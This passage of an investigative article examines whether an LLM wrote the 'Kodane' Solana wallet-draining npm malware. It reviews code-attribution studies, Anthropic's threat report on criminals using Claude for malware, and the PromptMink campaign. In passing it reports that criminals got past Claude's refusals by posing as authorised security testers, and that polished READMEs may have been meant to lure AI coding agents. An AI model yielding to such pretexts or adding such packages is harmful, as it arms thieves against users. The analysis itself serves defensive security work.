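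The README mentions several RPC endpoints, which may be accurate even though McCarty found only one in the script that moved the money. He also lists, without explanation, an address connected with the malware that ends in port 8899, the port Solana's code examples use for a Solana node. If that address was a second endpoint, cancelling the Helius key might not have stopped every copy of the drainer.

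All these mistakes remained through several releases. They are good evidence that nobody checked the text, but only modest evidence about who wrote it. LLMs often produce fluent text full of plausible but inconsistent details. However, people also write false advertising, and a thief has little reason to proofread it.

### Can code reveal which model wrote it?

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) tested this with much better methods than McCarty's. The researchers gave 20 LLMs the same 250 programming tasks, ten times each, and collected 50,000 programs for Node.js, the environment Kodane's malware used. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest.

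They also tested altered copies. In one set, a tool had shortened the names of variables and functions. In another, a tool had disguised the code and a second tool had partly restored it. Their own classifier, CodeT5-JSA, named the right model this often:

| Code | 5 GPT models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
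| Disguised, partly restored | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

Random guessing would have been right 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. Removing comments and formatting had nearly the same effect as shortening names, so a classifier doesn't need the comments that impressed McCarty. The researchers found the clearest differences in dataflow, which is how values pass between parts of a program. Pairs of GPT-4o programs had a median dataflow similarity of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 when a GPT-4o program was paired with a GPT-5 program.

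Other studies have found similar results. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues distinguished C programs by five LLMs, including Claude 3.5, with about 95% accuracy. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences among four LLMs in four programming languages. So the idea that Claude's code has a recognisable style is sound, though even a person who uses Claude a lot may not recognise it reliably.

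These results don't carry over easily to a real piece of malware. The classifier that Tihanyi and colleagues built can only choose among the 20 models it was trained on, so it would attribute a program to one of them even if a human or an unfamiliar model had written it. The researchers list this as a limitation, and they didn't test code written to imitate another style.

Mixed authorship is a bigger problem here, since Kodane could have written the drainer and asked an LLM to tidy it up and add comments. *Droid* (2025) reports that most existing detectors struggle with code that an LLM has refined, and are almost useless when someone has made a model's code look human. Kodane doesn't seem to have tried to hide an AI style, but might well have edited the code by hand over 19 versions.

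McCarty published digital fingerprints of the four malicious files, so researchers who have copies can confirm they match. Running the files through several classifiers, alongside human-written malware for comparison, would be a better test of AI authorship than counting emojis. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Cases with stronger evidence

An AI company can sometimes settle the question from its own records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published the month after the Kodane takedown, describes a criminal based in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The criminal sold it for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build the difficult parts without Claude. The report also describes a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people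 upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic could connect an account to the finished malware, which no outsider could do by studying the malware's style.

None of the malware cases in that report is Kodane's, and Anthropic has made no known public statement about the package. Little can be concluded from this, because the report covers only selected examples. Anthropic might have been able to search its records for a name as unusual as `EnhancedStealthWalletDrainer`, but whether it did is not publicly known.

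The explicit names don't rule out Claude, even though Anthropic trains it to refuse requests for malware. The criminals in Anthropic's report got past such safeguards, in one case by claiming to be authorised security testers. Kodane could have done the same or used a model with weaker safeguards.

Evidence can also survive in the files themselves. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign of malicious packages that the security firm ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. On 28 February 2026, a change to a cryptocurrency trading program added one of the group's bait packages, which brought in the malware. The project's records list Claude Opus as a co-author of that change.

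This written record shows Claude's involvement in the project that took in the malware, but not that Claude wrote the malware. As evidence of AI authorship, Pezo cites a leftover LLM question in a malicious package's README about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit" (make it harder to read). This is far more convincing than emojis, although it doesn't identify the model. Kodane's README contains nothing similar.

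### Did AI make the malware better?

The general argument that AI helps malware authors is reasonable. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* explains that defenders used to catch many malicious packages by their broken English, thin documentation or obviously copied code. Generative AI can remove those signs. McCarty saw the same danger in Kodane's fluent documentation.

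But this package's fluent text openly described the malware, which revealed more than a few vague sentences in bad English would have. Pezo suspects that PromptMink's polished READMEs were meant for AI coding agents, which choose packages for their users. Kodane's README would have been poorly suited to fooling an agent, which is more likely than a hurried human to read past the introduction.

Kodane also left the command-and-control server open and the Helius access key in the code. An LLM may have made these mistakes without Kodane noticing, or Kodane may have made them alone. Safety's automated system caught the malware within two days.

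AI could still have saved time. With an LLM, someone with modest skills could have built the installer and the background monitor and kept releasing new versions so quickly. But there is no earlier malware by Kodane for comparison, and no record of what Kodane could do without AI. Anthropic had direct evidence from the ransomware seller's account that the seller depended on AI, but no comparable evidence about Kodane is public.

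PromptMink is a better example of AI-assisted malware becoming more effective. Over seven months, its makers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages and moved from lightly disguised JavaScript to compiled programs, which are much harder to inspect. They still repeatedly published readable, heavily commented copies of their code by mistake, which helped ReversingLabs work out what it did.

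### Who was Kodane?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the account. McCarty notes that "kodane" means child or offspring in Japanese, so the author might be Japanese, though anyone can choose a Japanese user name. But he also writes that npm's timestamps suggest someone in the UTC+5 time zone, four hours behind Japan.

He doesn't explain how he worked that out. npm records publication times in UTC, so the timestamps don't show the publisher's time zone. He presumably looked at when Kodane was active and assumed normal waking or working hours. Two days of uploads is a small sample for this, especially if Kodane was working through the night to fix bugs.

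McCarty then names Russia, China and India as possible countries of origin, but they fit UTC+5 poorly. China uses UTC+8 and India UTC+5:30. Russia's Urals region uses UTC+5, but Moscow uses UTC+3. He leaves out Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which all use UTC+5. An estimate loose enough to include both Moscow and Beijing would also include much of Asia and parts of eastern Europe and Africa.

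If an LLM wrote the text, its good English also doesn't help identify who was behind it. Investigators often look for spelling mistakes, odd phrases or comments in another language, and an LLM can remove all of these. Anthropic makes a similar point about the ransomware seller, whose code was harder to trace to a person because its style came from AI.

There is no good reason to connect Kodane with Famous Chollima. Pezo attributes PromptMink to the group partly because of its servers on the hosting service Vercel, the addresses those servers used for stolen data, its patience in developing one package for six months, and its interest in cryptocurrency. Only the interest in cryptocurrency is visible in Kodane's case, and a great many thieves share it.

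The attacker's accounts are more promising leads. McCarty lists a Gmail address containing the name "apexoperationsinc", though he doesn't say where he found it. Railway hosted the server, and Helius issued the access key. Those companies may have sign-up details, payment records or the attacker's login IP addresses. These could identify a person, or at least a country, much more reliably than Kodane's publishing times.
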